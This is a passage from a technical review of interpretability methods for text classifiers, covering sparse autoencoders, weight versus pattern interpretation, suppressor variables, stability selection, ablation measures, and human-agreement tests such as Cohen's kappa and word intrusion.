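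### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of large language models. A basic version computes

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

and training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + … + zₚ). Here x is the list of numbers in one layer of the language model at one token. The first line is the encoder, which takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each atom, adds a constant, and replaces negative results with zero. The second is the decoder, which adds up the active atoms to give an approximation of x. Each column of W₂ is an atom.

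The loss is nearly the same as the sparse coding objective, but the program obtains the code differently. Sparse coding solves a new minimization problem for every text, while the encoder computes the code in one step. This makes the encoder fast enough for millions of tokens but less exact. In the two-number example, suppose the encoder computes "film" as x₁ − 0.75x₂, "dreary" as 1.25x₂ and "dull" as x₂ − 1.33x₁. For (0.8, 0.6), it returns 0.35 "film" and 0.75 "dreary", the best exact code. For (0, 1), the vector of "dull" itself, it returns 1.00 "dull" but also 1.25 "dreary", when "dreary" should be zero. With these three atoms, no choice of weights makes a one-step encoder exact for every vector. Training finds a compromise, so an atom may be active in a text whose best code doesn't include it.

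The encoder produces one code per token, so classifying a whole text requires a rule for combining the codes. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) take each atom's highest activation in the text. Their dictionary has 65,536 atoms, of which 61,521 came with a description.

There are too many atoms to name by hand, so the usual method is to collect the texts in which an atom is most active and ask another language model what they have in common. These texts can be misleading, though, if the atom's weaker activations have other causes. Jiang and colleagues instead show the model ten phrases chosen at random from those that activate the atom and ten from those that don't. They still needed to rename the 200 most important atoms before comparing the output of different AI systems, to reduce the effect of bad names.

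They also tested the names against known differences by having one model answer the same questions in different tones and checking which atoms became more common. GPT-5 graded how well the top five atoms matched the real difference, giving 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The average was 0.8. Some matches were indirect. For an "organized" tone, one of the atoms was "Q/A transition points in educational content", and a reader who saw only that name would probably not think of organization.

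### Accuracy against simpler classifiers

If an autoencoder's atoms correspond to the concepts in a language model, a classifier built on them should have an advantage, especially with few training examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 two-class datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. For each dataset, they selected the atoms whose average activation differed most between the classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear classifier on these atoms with an L1 penalty. They compared it with five standard methods, including plain logistic regression, that used the language model's activations directly.

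For each dataset, they chose the best method on separate validation data and recorded its result on the test data, first with only the standard methods available and then with the autoencoder classifiers added. They did this because, with enough variants of the autoencoder, one is likely to win on the test data by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder classifiers were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them lowered average performance slightly. Adding them also brought no overall gain when the training data was scarce, had unequal class sizes or contained wrong labels.

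Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They added up each atom's activations over all the tokens in a text, set the result to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and gave the classifier these values for every atom in the dictionary. On tasks such as recognising toxic comments and attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, the classifier's macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) was above 0.8. It generally scored higher than a classifier using weighted word counts, and higher than one using the model's activations at the last token.

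The choice of baseline probably explains much of the disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues' atoms draw on the whole text, while their baseline uses only the last token's activations. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests on a random subset of their datasets, autoencoder classifiers that used only the last token beat the standard methods 2.2% of the time, and those that used the whole text did so 19.6% of the time. That figure dropped to 8.7% when the standard methods also used the whole text. Gallifant and colleagues point to differences in the tasks and in how the two groups selected atoms.

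How the atoms are selected also matters for interpretation. A classifier that uses every atom in a dictionary of 16,000 or more has too many for someone to read. But Kantamneni and colleagues got better results with more atoms per classifier and with autoencoders that activate more atoms per token. In the multilingual tests of Gallifant and colleagues, however, lists of 10 to 50 atoms had a better average than the full set when transfer between languages was included, although the full set had the highest individual scores.

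In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions a teacher or reviewer could read and inspect. Their system takes activations from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and converts them into atoms. The highest atom number they print is 15,950, which suggests about 16,000 atoms per layer, or 64,000 in total.

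Another language model then describes each atom in at most 20 words. It is given ten documents from across the range of activations, including some in which the atom is inactive. To check the description, the model uses it to predict how strongly the atom is active in 50 documents. The final classifier, which is linear with an L1 penalty, can use only atoms whose predicted and actual activations have a correlation of at least 0.7.

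They built three versions. One uses ready-made autoencoders on the original language model, another adapts those autoencoders to the detection data, and the last applies adapted autoencoders to a language model that they had already trained as a detector. That trained detector, without any restriction to atoms, is the main point of comparison. The table gives F1 scores on texts from the same collection as the training data and on three sets of less familiar texts:

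| Detector | Familiar texts | New set 1 | New set 2 | New set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, unrestricted | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Atoms of the trained detector | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Atoms of the original model, adapted autoencoders | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Atoms of the original model, ready-made autoencoders | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Hand-designed features of style and grammar | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

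A readable classifier can thus come close to an unreadable one, and it is far better than the older kind of readable detector. However, F1 does not show how much the readable version loses when false accusations must be rare. If a detector may wrongly accuse no more than 5% of human writers, the unrestricted detector catches 74.9% of the AI-written texts in the last set, while the version built from its atoms catches 64.5%. This comparison may be more relevant to a university than F1.

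The original model's atoms work remarkably well on unfamiliar texts, but it isn't clear that the atoms themselves are the reason. Training a language model as a detector seems to make it specialize in the training collection, and any classifier on the original model would avoid that. The main comparison doesn't include a simple linear classifier on the original model's activations, the baseline that did well for Kantamneni and colleagues.

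### Good names or a good fit

Word atoms have names from the start, but the available words may fit the embedding badly. Learning atoms from the data allows a closer fit, but researchers then have to guess each atom's name from a sample of texts. The difference in fit isn't always large. At the same sparsity, Templeton's word atoms had only slightly more reconstruction error than a learned dictionary.

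Kantamneni and colleagues give examples of how the guesses go wrong. One atom recognised places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another was described as "mentions of living rooms", which was accurate for English. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the atom did not activate on the French phrase. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text with the phrase above one without it, fell from 0.99 to 0.64.

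A description can also be too broad because the sample contains no counterexamples. Dugan and colleagues imagine an atom that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs without "Hello" in the data, the description will probably just mention "Tom", and it will get a perfect score on the check. In an informal test, about half the descriptions they examined were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

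Selecting atoms by how well a description predicts them may also favour narrow atoms. Dugan and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.85 for a detector of AI-written peer reviews, and its most influential atoms included "the word 'thorough'" and "opening square bracket in list or string literals". These are good names, but close to the strings Wan and colleagues extracted.

### What the remainder can hide

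With any dictionary, the code leaves a remainder, h − Dz, that no atom or name describes. The remainder can't affect the decisions of a classifier that works on the codes, as Templeton's does. But when the code is used to explain a classifier that doesn't, such as the news classifier of Kerrigan and colleagues, part of each decision may come from the remainder.

A small remainder can change a classifier's answer. In the two-number example without "film", the best positive code was 0.96 "dreary", and the remainder made up only 8% of the embedding's squared length. Suppose a classifier computes 5x₁ − 5x₂ and answers "yes" if the result is above zero. The original embedding, (0.8, 0.6), scores 1.0, but the version rebuilt from the code, (0.576, 0.768), scores −0.96. The explanation would then attribute the "yes" to "dreary", although it is due entirely to the remainder.

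The remainder in SpLiCE appears to contain some semantic information. Bhalla and colleagues believe it is mostly non-semantic "noise", because their codes classify well despite fitting the embeddings poorly. But when they added the class names to the dictionary, accuracy rose significantly on ImageNet, a set of photographs with many animal species. "Red-breasted merganser", for example, is not a common one- or two-word phrase, so information that helped to identify the bird had previously been in the remainder.

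Trifonov and colleagues showed this kind of loss by training a network to reconstruct sentences from their sparse codes. The results were usually grammatical and on a related topic, but details changed. "Two cars parked on the sidewalk" became "two buses parked on the curb", and an open box "containing four cucumbers" became one that "makes delicious doughnuts".

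## Measuring which atoms drive a decision

If a classifier is linear and works directly on the codes, researchers can calculate exactly how much each atom adds to a score, although correlated atoms make the result easy to misread. When the atoms only describe the inside of a larger model, researchers can't calculate this directly and have to remove atoms to see whether the prediction changes.

### Contributions in a linear classifier

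In a linear classifier such as the invented spam filter, the score is exactly the sum of the contributions and the constant, so a list of these terms is completely faithful to the last step of the decision.

Measuring how much each atom contributes to a score doesn't explain how the text activated that atom. With Wan and colleagues' nearest-match coding, "call" can contribute to the score of a message that doesn't contain the word. Dugan and colleagues' detector of AI-written text has a linear final classifier, but a language model with billions of parameters produces the activations. A teacher using the detector can see which atoms raised an essay's score, but not what in the essay activated them.

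The contributions also depend on a choice of starting point. The same score can be split in another way that is just as exact:

score = average score + Σ weight × (activation − average activation)

Suppose "call" occurs in half of all messages and "home" in a fifth. In the prize message, "call" now contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3 instead of 0.6. "Home" is absent, so it contributed nothing before, but now it contributes −0.9 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.18. The values differ because the second method compares the message with an average one instead of an empty one. A display of active atoms would omit "home", even though its absence makes the message a little more suspicious than average.

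### A large weight on an uninformative word

Even an exact contribution can give the wrong idea about the data. Suppose people use "free" in two ways, in promotions ("free ringtone") and in the phrase "free time", and "time" occurs only in that phrase. Every spam message contains one promotional "free", no legitimate message does, and half the messages in each class contain "free time". The atoms count occurrences:

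| Message | "free" | "time" | "free" − "time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spam with "free time" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate with "free time" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Free" alone can't separate the classes, because a count of 1 occurs in both. If the classes are equally large, the best cut-off on its count classifies 75% of messages correctly. Subtracting the count of "time" cancels the ordinary uses of "free", and the rule "free" − "time" > 0.5 classifies every message correctly. This rule gives "time" a weight of −1, as large as the +1 for "free". "Time" is equally common in both classes, but a reader who saw its weight would probably conclude that it is typical of legitimate messages.

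*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. One sensor might pick up a brain signal together with the heartbeat, while another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets a large weight although it contains no brain signal. In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative measurement twice the weight of the informative one. The informative measurement has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the uninformative one 0.04, but their weighted combination reaches 0.92.

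They propose converting the weights into what they call a pattern, which shows how strongly each measurement varies with the classifier's output. For a single score, the formula comes down to

pattern of an atom = covariance of the atom with the score / variance of the score

In the "free time" example, the score has a variance of 0.25, a covariance of 0.25 with "free", and a covariance of zero with "time". The weights are +1 and −1, but the pattern is 1 and 0, which correctly shows that only "free" differs between the classes.

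Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 measurement channels, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65, and a penalty on the squared weights raised it to 0.76. The converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99, whichever classifier they came from. So even a classifier that uses few words can give weight to a word only because it cancels something else.

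Patterns also have a limitation. Unlike the weights, which describe how the classifier computes the score, patterns describe what high-scoring texts tend to contain, whether or not the classifier uses it. The invented filter has no atom for "prize", but "prize" would still have a strong pattern because messages with "claim" probably often contain "prize" too.

Statisticians call a variable like "time" a *suppressor* because it improves a prediction without being associated with the outcome. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure normally rises with age, a model may still use age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual.

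They argue that an explanation should give importance only to variables that are statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods fail this test, including SHAP and LIME, which divide a prediction among its inputs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found that many such methods do poorly on simulated data with suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that the methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which affect both the inputs and the outcome.

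Removing the atom doesn't reveal the problem either. Without "time", the filter gives legitimate messages about free time a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and sends them to the spam folder, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A test that measures importance by this drop would confirm that "time" matters.

In one sense the test would be right, because a spammer who adds just the word "time" to a message lowers its score from 0.5 to −0.5 and gets past the filter. This can be predicted from the word's weight but not from its pattern. (Adding "free time" wouldn't change the score, because the two contributions cancel.) The requirement of Haufe, Wilming and colleagues is therefore too strict for someone who only wants to know what the classifier does. But it is reasonable for someone who wants to learn what distinguishes spam from other messages, or to judge whether the classifier has learned something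 sensible.

In *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification* (2020), L1 selection on film reviews chose "woman" as a negative word. Negative reviews in the collection may use the word more often, the word may offset some other word, or it may have been selected by chance. The weight is compatible with all three explanations. Counting "woman" in each class would help separate the first from the second, and repeating the selection on different samples would help test the third.

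### Correlated words and unstable selections

Suppose "prize" and "claim" always occur together, and their weights should add 2.0 to the classifier's score. Training could put all the weight on "prize", all of it on "claim", or 1.0 on each. The predictions are identical in each case, and so is the L1 penalty, because the absolute weights add up to 2.0. A penalty on the squared weights would favour the even split, where it is 1² + 1² = 2 instead of 2² = 4.

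Words in real texts are never exactly interchangeable, but two can be so close that a few extra messages determine which one the program selects. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a simple case. The outcome depends on a strong hidden variable and a weaker visible one. In place of the hidden variable, the program is given two equally good, slightly noisy copies of it. As the amount of data grows and the copies become more alike, the Lasso tends to select one of the copies first, each with equal probability, then the weaker variable, and only later the other copy. Which copy appears on the list is a matter of chance, so a reader who sees "prize" but not "claim" shouldn't conclude that "claim" is irrelevant.

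Resampling can expose this instability. In *stability selection*, a method introduced by Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, the program repeatedly draws a random half of the data and selects atoms from it. A later version also uses the other half each time. With B random splits, each atom gets the score

selection proportion = number of halves in which the program selects the atom / 2B

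The final list contains the atoms selected in more than a chosen proportion of the halves. Under mild assumptions, the method limits the expected number of false selections. An atom selected in 95% of the halves is much less likely to have been selected by chance than one selected in 20%.

The proportions are misleading for words that can substitute for each other. If the program selects "prize" in 52 of 100 halves and "claim" in the other 48, both look unreliable, although it selected one of them every time. A weaker word with no close substitute could be selected in all 100. Faletto and Bien call this vote splitting. They simulated 200 cases with ten good copies of an important hidden variable, ten weaker variables and 80 irrelevant ones. Any of the copies would have been a better choice for prediction than any weaker or irrelevant variable, but many of the weaker variables were selected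 more often.

Their remedy is to group correlated variables and count how often the program selects at least one member of each group. "Prize" and "claim" would then get a joint score of 100. This requires someone to know or estimate the groups in advance. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, instead change the L1 penalty so that the program favours some variables from the start. They first rank all variables by how useful they are for prediction, taking correlations into account. The variable with rank r then gets 1 − 1/r of the normal penalty, so the first gets none, the second gets half and the tenth gets 90%. This makes the selections more stable, but if the ranking is wrong, the program will make the same bad choice more consistently.

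The selection method also affects the list. Jia and colleagues compared four methods on *New York Times* articles, and each gave a different list for China. The Lasso and L1-penalized logistic regression each returned 13 phrases, 11 of which were the same. The Lasso's list also included "exports" and "tibet", while the logistic regression list included "staterun" and "euna lee", the name of a journalist whom North Korea had detained. Ranking phrases by correlation returned several variants of the same phrases, such as "in beijing", "from beijing" and "the beijing". The simplest method, which selects phrases that are frequent in articles about China, mostly returned words like "and" and "the".

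Only two phrases, "global" and "contributed research", appeared in exactly the same form on all four lists. The second presumably comes from the credit line the newspaper prints when a researcher has helped with an article. A phrase can therefore be selected consistently without identifying anything about the subject. Jia and colleagues assume that many phrases are somewhat relevant and don't expect a short list of truly relevant ones to exist. They use a sparse method because readers need a short summary.

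The sparse codes themselves have the same problem. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, note that when several word atoms are highly correlated, an L1 penalty tends to put just one of them into the code. Learned dictionaries can also change between training runs. When Xia and Zhu trained Subramanian and colleagues' dictionary twice, the top dimensions overlapped by only 7%.

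### Removing atoms from a larger model

The atoms that Kerrigan and colleagues added to their news classifier have no weights to read, so researchers test such atoms by *ablation*. They stop the model at one layer, where it represents the text as a list of numbers h, and compute the sparse code and the approximation ĥ. They then set one atom j to zero, rebuild the approximation, and run the rest of the model from there. The atom had an effect if the model's answer changes.

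Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, set out the usual measures. The first checks whether the atoms are an adequate substitute for the original activations:

recovery accuracy = share of texts for which ĥ leads to the same class as h

The two-number example in which the remainder turned a "yes" into a "no" would count as a failure here. The other measures concern a single atom:

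flip rate of atom j = share of texts for which removing j from ĥ changes the class

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |p − p′|

Here p and p′ are the model's probabilities for a class with and without the atom, and the sum runs over all classes. If the probabilities of three classes change from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.15, but the predicted class stays the same. A change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 flips the class with a distance of only 0.02. But Le Bail and colleagues found that the two measures are highly correlated and rank the methods they compared in the same order.

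The flip rate and the distance start from ĥ, not h, so if recovery accuracy is low, both measures describe a model that behaves differently from the original. High recovery accuracy doesn't prove that the atoms are good, because recovering a choice between four news topics only requires enough information to tell the topics apart.

Researchers also have to decide which texts to average over. Suppose an atom is active in 50 of 1,000 texts, and removing it changes the class of 20. Its flip rate is 2% over all texts but 40% over the texts where it is active. Another atom is active in every text and changes the class of 50, so its rate is 5% either way. The first average suggests that the second atom is more important, and the second average suggests the opposite. Since setting an inactive atom to zero changes nothing, the two rates have a simple relationship:

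flip rate over all texts = flip rate where active × share of texts where active

The rate over all texts shows how much the classifier depends on the atom in general. The rate over active texts is more useful for explaining a particular decision, because a reader only sees an atom when it is active. But this rate can be unreliable for rare atoms, because an atom that is active in only one text and happens to flip that text's classification would score 100%.

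### Training the dictionary and a classifier together

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a model's activations, whether or not they matter for the classification. Le Bail and colleagues developed ClassifSAE to concentrate the relevant information in a small set of atoms. It uses the activations at the single token from which the model produces its answer, so that each atom describes the whole text. The autoencoder has twice as many atoms as the layer has dimensions, and ten are active for each text.

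Training combines three losses. The first is the usual reconstruction error. The second comes from a linear classifier that receives only a chosen subset of the atoms and predicts the language model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. This pushes the information behind the answer into the subset, while the remaining atoms help with reconstruction. The third penalizes any atom that is active in more than 10% of the texts in a training batch. Without this penalty, some atoms were active in much of the dataset and strongly correlated with each other.

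The researchers tried this with seven language models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to a Llama model (8 billion). The tasks were classifying news topics (AG News), film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Each method used 20 atoms to describe the decisions. The comparison methods included a plain sparse autoencoder and independent component analysis (ICA), an older technique that separates a signal into statistically independent parts. ConceptSHAP learns directions from which the model can recover its predictions. HI-Concept does too, but its training also rewards directions whose removal changes the predictions.

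To measure interpretability without human readers, they introduced a score called ConceptSim. For each atom, it takes the texts that activate the atom clearly and converts them into text embeddings with a separate model. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of these texts, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. They then rescaled it to make the datasets comparable. The table shows averages over the seven models, calculated from their results, with the flip rate measured where the atom is active:

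| Method | Recovery accuracy | Flip rate | ConceptSim (rescaled) | Share of texts where an atom is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Plain autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

ClassifSAE has the most coherent atoms and the second-highest flip rate. HI-Concept's atoms have more influence, as expected, because its training rewards something very close to the flip rate, but the texts that activate each one have less in common. HI-Concept also had a lower ConceptSim than ConceptSHAP on every model. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that influence trades off against interpretability. When they tested ClassifSAE with and without its different parts, the added classifier mainly increased the atoms' influence, and the penalty on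 frequent atoms mainly increased ConceptSim.

The trade-off varies by model. On the Llama model, ClassifSAE had a flip rate of 17.6% and HI-Concept only 7.3%. On a Mistral model of similar size, HI-Concept had the highest rate and the plain autoencoder was slightly ahead of ClassifSAE. The order on Llama also reverses if the rates are averaged over all texts. Multiplying them by how often the atoms are active gives roughly 4.5% for HI-Concept and 1.8% for ClassifSAE.

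ConceptSim is at best indirect evidence that an atom stands for a concept. AG News has four topics of equal size, so an atom that is active in 60% of the articles must occur in several topics, and its texts can't be very similar. Part of ClassifSAE's advantage therefore probably comes from the limit on how often its atoms may be active. An atom that means "sports news" would also score well, although it only restates the class. Some of the paper's example atoms for AG News are more specific, such as those it labels "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam", which are both finer than the topic of science and technology.

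ClassifSAE also trains quickly, because it skips the later layers of the language model. With the Llama model and AG News, training took about 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept.

### Where ablation misleads

Ablation replaces an activation with a value that may never have occurred in that situation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice because it isn't inherently neutral for a model's components. Researchers can instead insert the component's average activation, its activation on a different text, or the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

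These replacements measure different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while replacing it with its average removes only the varying part. If a component always adds the same amount, zeroing it may ruin the predictions even though it carries no information about any particular text. The same choice arises with the linear classifier, where the baseline can be an empty text or an average one.

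The choice sometimes makes little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed units from language models in both ways and compared the drops in performance on grammar tests. The two sets of results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 for five model families, but at only 0.541 for GPT-2. Average activations were near zero in the five families but often far from zero in GPT-2. A sparse atom that is active in 9% of texts is usually at zero anyway, so zero is a more natural replacement for it than for an atom active in half of them.

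Even an ordinary value can produce a combination that never occurs in the data. In the "free time" example, "time" is zero in half of all messages, but no message has "free" at 2 and "time" at 0. Removing "time" from a spam message that contains the phrase creates that combination. A linear rule still responds predictably, but a neural network's response to inputs outside its training data may be unpredictable.

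Redundancy creates the opposite error by making an atom that matters look unimportant. In the filter from the beginning, the prize message scores 1.8. It remains spam without "free" (0.6) and without "call" (1.2). Without both, the score is 0, which is not above the threshold, so the message gets through. Testing one atom at a time would suggest that neither word matters.

Le Bail and colleagues found signs of redundancy among atoms when they removed them in groups. Using AG News and one of the smaller models, they assigned each atom to the topic in which it was relatively most active, then removed the strongest 25%, 50%, 70% and 100% of a topic's atoms. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily as more atoms were removed. With the plain autoencoder, removing part of a group lowered accuracy less, but removing the whole group lowered it about as much as with ClassifSAE. The plain autoencoder's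 atoms seem to have duplicated each other, so the loss of any one of them would matter little.

Another check is to keep a set of components and remove everything else. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested both keeping and removing attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. In one Llama model, keeping a selected set of heads and setting the others to zero preserved 69.9% of the full model's accuracy. Removing the same set lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests redundancy as one explanation for why the model kept most of its accuracy in both tests, and another is that the heads outside the set had been interfering.

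Measuring an atom's effect also requires a control, because removing any direction of the same size might disturb the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of two language models to predict which output token each atom promotes, then removed the atom from a text that activated it strongly. As a control, they removed another atom that was active at the same position and had the same size, but whose weights didn't point to a coherent set of tokens. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the first atom changed the predicted token's score more. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

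These atoms evidently had a specific effect on the output. But Liu and Deng argue that a name based on the texts that activate an atom can be accurate without showing what removing the atom would change.

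## Testing an atom's name with independent readers

Removing an atom can show that a classifier depends on it, but not whether the atom's name is right. Social scientists face a similar problem when they sort documents by a quality they can't simply count, such as aggressive language. As Wang and colleagues describe the usual procedure, researchers write a codebook defining the category, have several people apply it independently, and report how well the results agree. The same test works for atoms. If people who see only the definition disagree about which texts it fits, someone reading the classifier's explanation can't know which texts the name refers to.

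The texts that readers mark also have to match the atom's activations. Readers would probably agree about which messages contain a "free offer", but that was still the wrong name for the spam filter's atom "free".

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people go through 100 messages and mark those that offer something at no cost. Each marks 15, and they agree on 90 messages, because both mark the same 10 and both leave the same 80 unmarked. Agreement of 90% sounds high, but two people who each marked 15 messages at random would also agree on most of them. They would both mark a given message with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which adds up to 0.745. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

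kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The same 90% can correspond to very different values:

| Messages each person marks | Messages both mark | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.745 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

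In the last row, the two people never mark the same message. The correction matters especially for sparse codes, because most atoms are inactive in most texts, so raw agreement will be high for almost any name.

### Finding the word that does not belong

Kappa requires a definition, and many learned atoms don't have one. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test that doesn't need a definition. It was designed for topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. In this word-intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and tries to pick out the intruder. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". The intruder always has a high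 probability in some other topic, so that it doesn't stand out just for being rare.

Chang and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of topic model, trained on *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles, with eight people answering each question. People did worst on topics from the model that was usually best at predicting unseen documents. In one topic made up mostly of political words, seven of the eight people picked "taxis", one of the topic's own words.

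Subramanian and colleagues used the test on word embeddings, with four top words and an intruder. They sampled 300 atoms from each sparse dictionary, asked three people about each, and took the majority answer. For the original embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, people found the intruder 23% and 26% of the time, barely better than guessing (20%). With the sparse autoencoder, they found it 68% and 75% of the time. An earlier sparse coding method with the same number of atoms reached 28% and 42%, so sparsity alone doesn't make atoms coherent. The comparison favours the autoencoder somewhat, because the researchers chose its settings using an automatic measure of coherence.

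*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes coherence as a reader's sense that a set of words together identifies a recognisable category. A set of words can be coherent in this sense without supporting a single name. Readers can pick out "apple" as the word that doesn't belong without agreeing on whether the other words mean "pets and farm animals" or "mammals", and these names lead to different predictions about whether the atom is active on "elephant". The test also uses only the words with the highest activations, so it can't show whether an atom is weakly active on something unrelated.

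The test also doesn't use the classifier. An atom for farm animals would score just as well if a spam filter gave it a weight of zero, and an atom with incoherent top words could have the largest weight.

Chang and colleagues' second test, topic intrusion, uses documents. People see the title and first few sentences of an article alongside four topics, three of which the model assigned to the article, and try to pick the one that doesn't belong. This checks whether the model's description fits the text, but still doesn't check how a classifier uses it.

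Researchers still use word intrusion. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) applied it to a specialised collection, despite naming the cost of human annotators as one of the main obstacles. It also introduced a test in which people judge whether a list of words comes from one topic or a mixture. This test can detect topics that are coherent but nearly identical.

### When one model defines and applies the concepts

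Another approach is to start with the names. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) proposed the text bottleneck model, in which a language model suggests concepts such as "service" or "food quality" and assigns each text a value for each concept. A linear classifier then predicts the class from these values alone. The procedure runs in rounds, and according to *ClinStructor* (2025), the language model looks at the texts with the largest errors after each round and suggests further concepts. Every text requires several queries to the language model, and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) gives the cost of these queries as the reason the method's tests used only about 250 texts from each dataset.

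Every atom in such a classifier has a name and a weight. But a language model determines the activation of an atom such as "food quality", and a reader may apply the phrase differently. Wang and colleagues call this a closed loop because only the model that writes the definition applies it. In their view, each concept is then a small classification problem, as opaque as the original.

### Making agreement a condition

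Wang and colleagues set two requirements for an atom. *Clarity* means that two annotators who see only its definition reach a kappa of at least 0.70. *Disentanglement* means that the atom doesn't merely restate the class, which they measure by its correlation with the class.

The method uses language models from three companies. The first model proposes definitions, initially by comparing random groups of texts from the two classes. Later it compares pairs of fairly similar texts from opposite classes, so that a broad difference in subject matter is less likely to explain the contrast. The method avoids nearly identical pairs because their remaining differences may be accidental.

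Each definition is either a surface pattern that a program can search for, such as "contains a final game score", or a step-by-step reading rule that requires some understanding of the text. The second model applies each definition to the texts, and the third does the same without seeing the second model's answers. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.70, the method discards the definition. Otherwise, the method keeps the definition only if adding it to the existing atoms improves predictions on held-out texts.

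Suppose two annotators make errors independently, each at a rate η. If a definition applies to half of all texts, kappa is (1 − 2η)², so a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to an error rate of about 8%. Wang and colleagues prove that the rate can't be higher for rarer or more common definitions, provided the errors are independent.

Across the ten tasks, with 1,000 texts each, the text bottleneck model and the researchers' method had nearly the same mean balanced accuracy (0.707 and 0.708), and each won five tasks. Both scored well below the sparse classifier that uses unnamed embedding dimensions. The researchers used one data split per task and ran the search for definitions only once, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary.

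The more important results come from people. Wang and colleagues recruited 194 raters for two tasks, recognising sarcasm and recognising news about science and technology. At least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts. The table shows the average kappa between pairs of people, and between the language model that supplied the activations and the majority of people:

| Comparison | Definitions screened for agreement | Text bottleneck concepts |
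|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, between people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Science and technology, between people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Sarcasm, model and majority | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology, model and majority | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The last two rows come closest to testing the names directly. A kappa of 0.26 means that a person who applies the description of a text bottleneck concept will often disagree with the value the classifier used. The classifier can still be accurate, and on sarcasm it beat the screened definitions. But someone who wants to contest a decision can't check it by applying the description.

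### Where the agreement comes from

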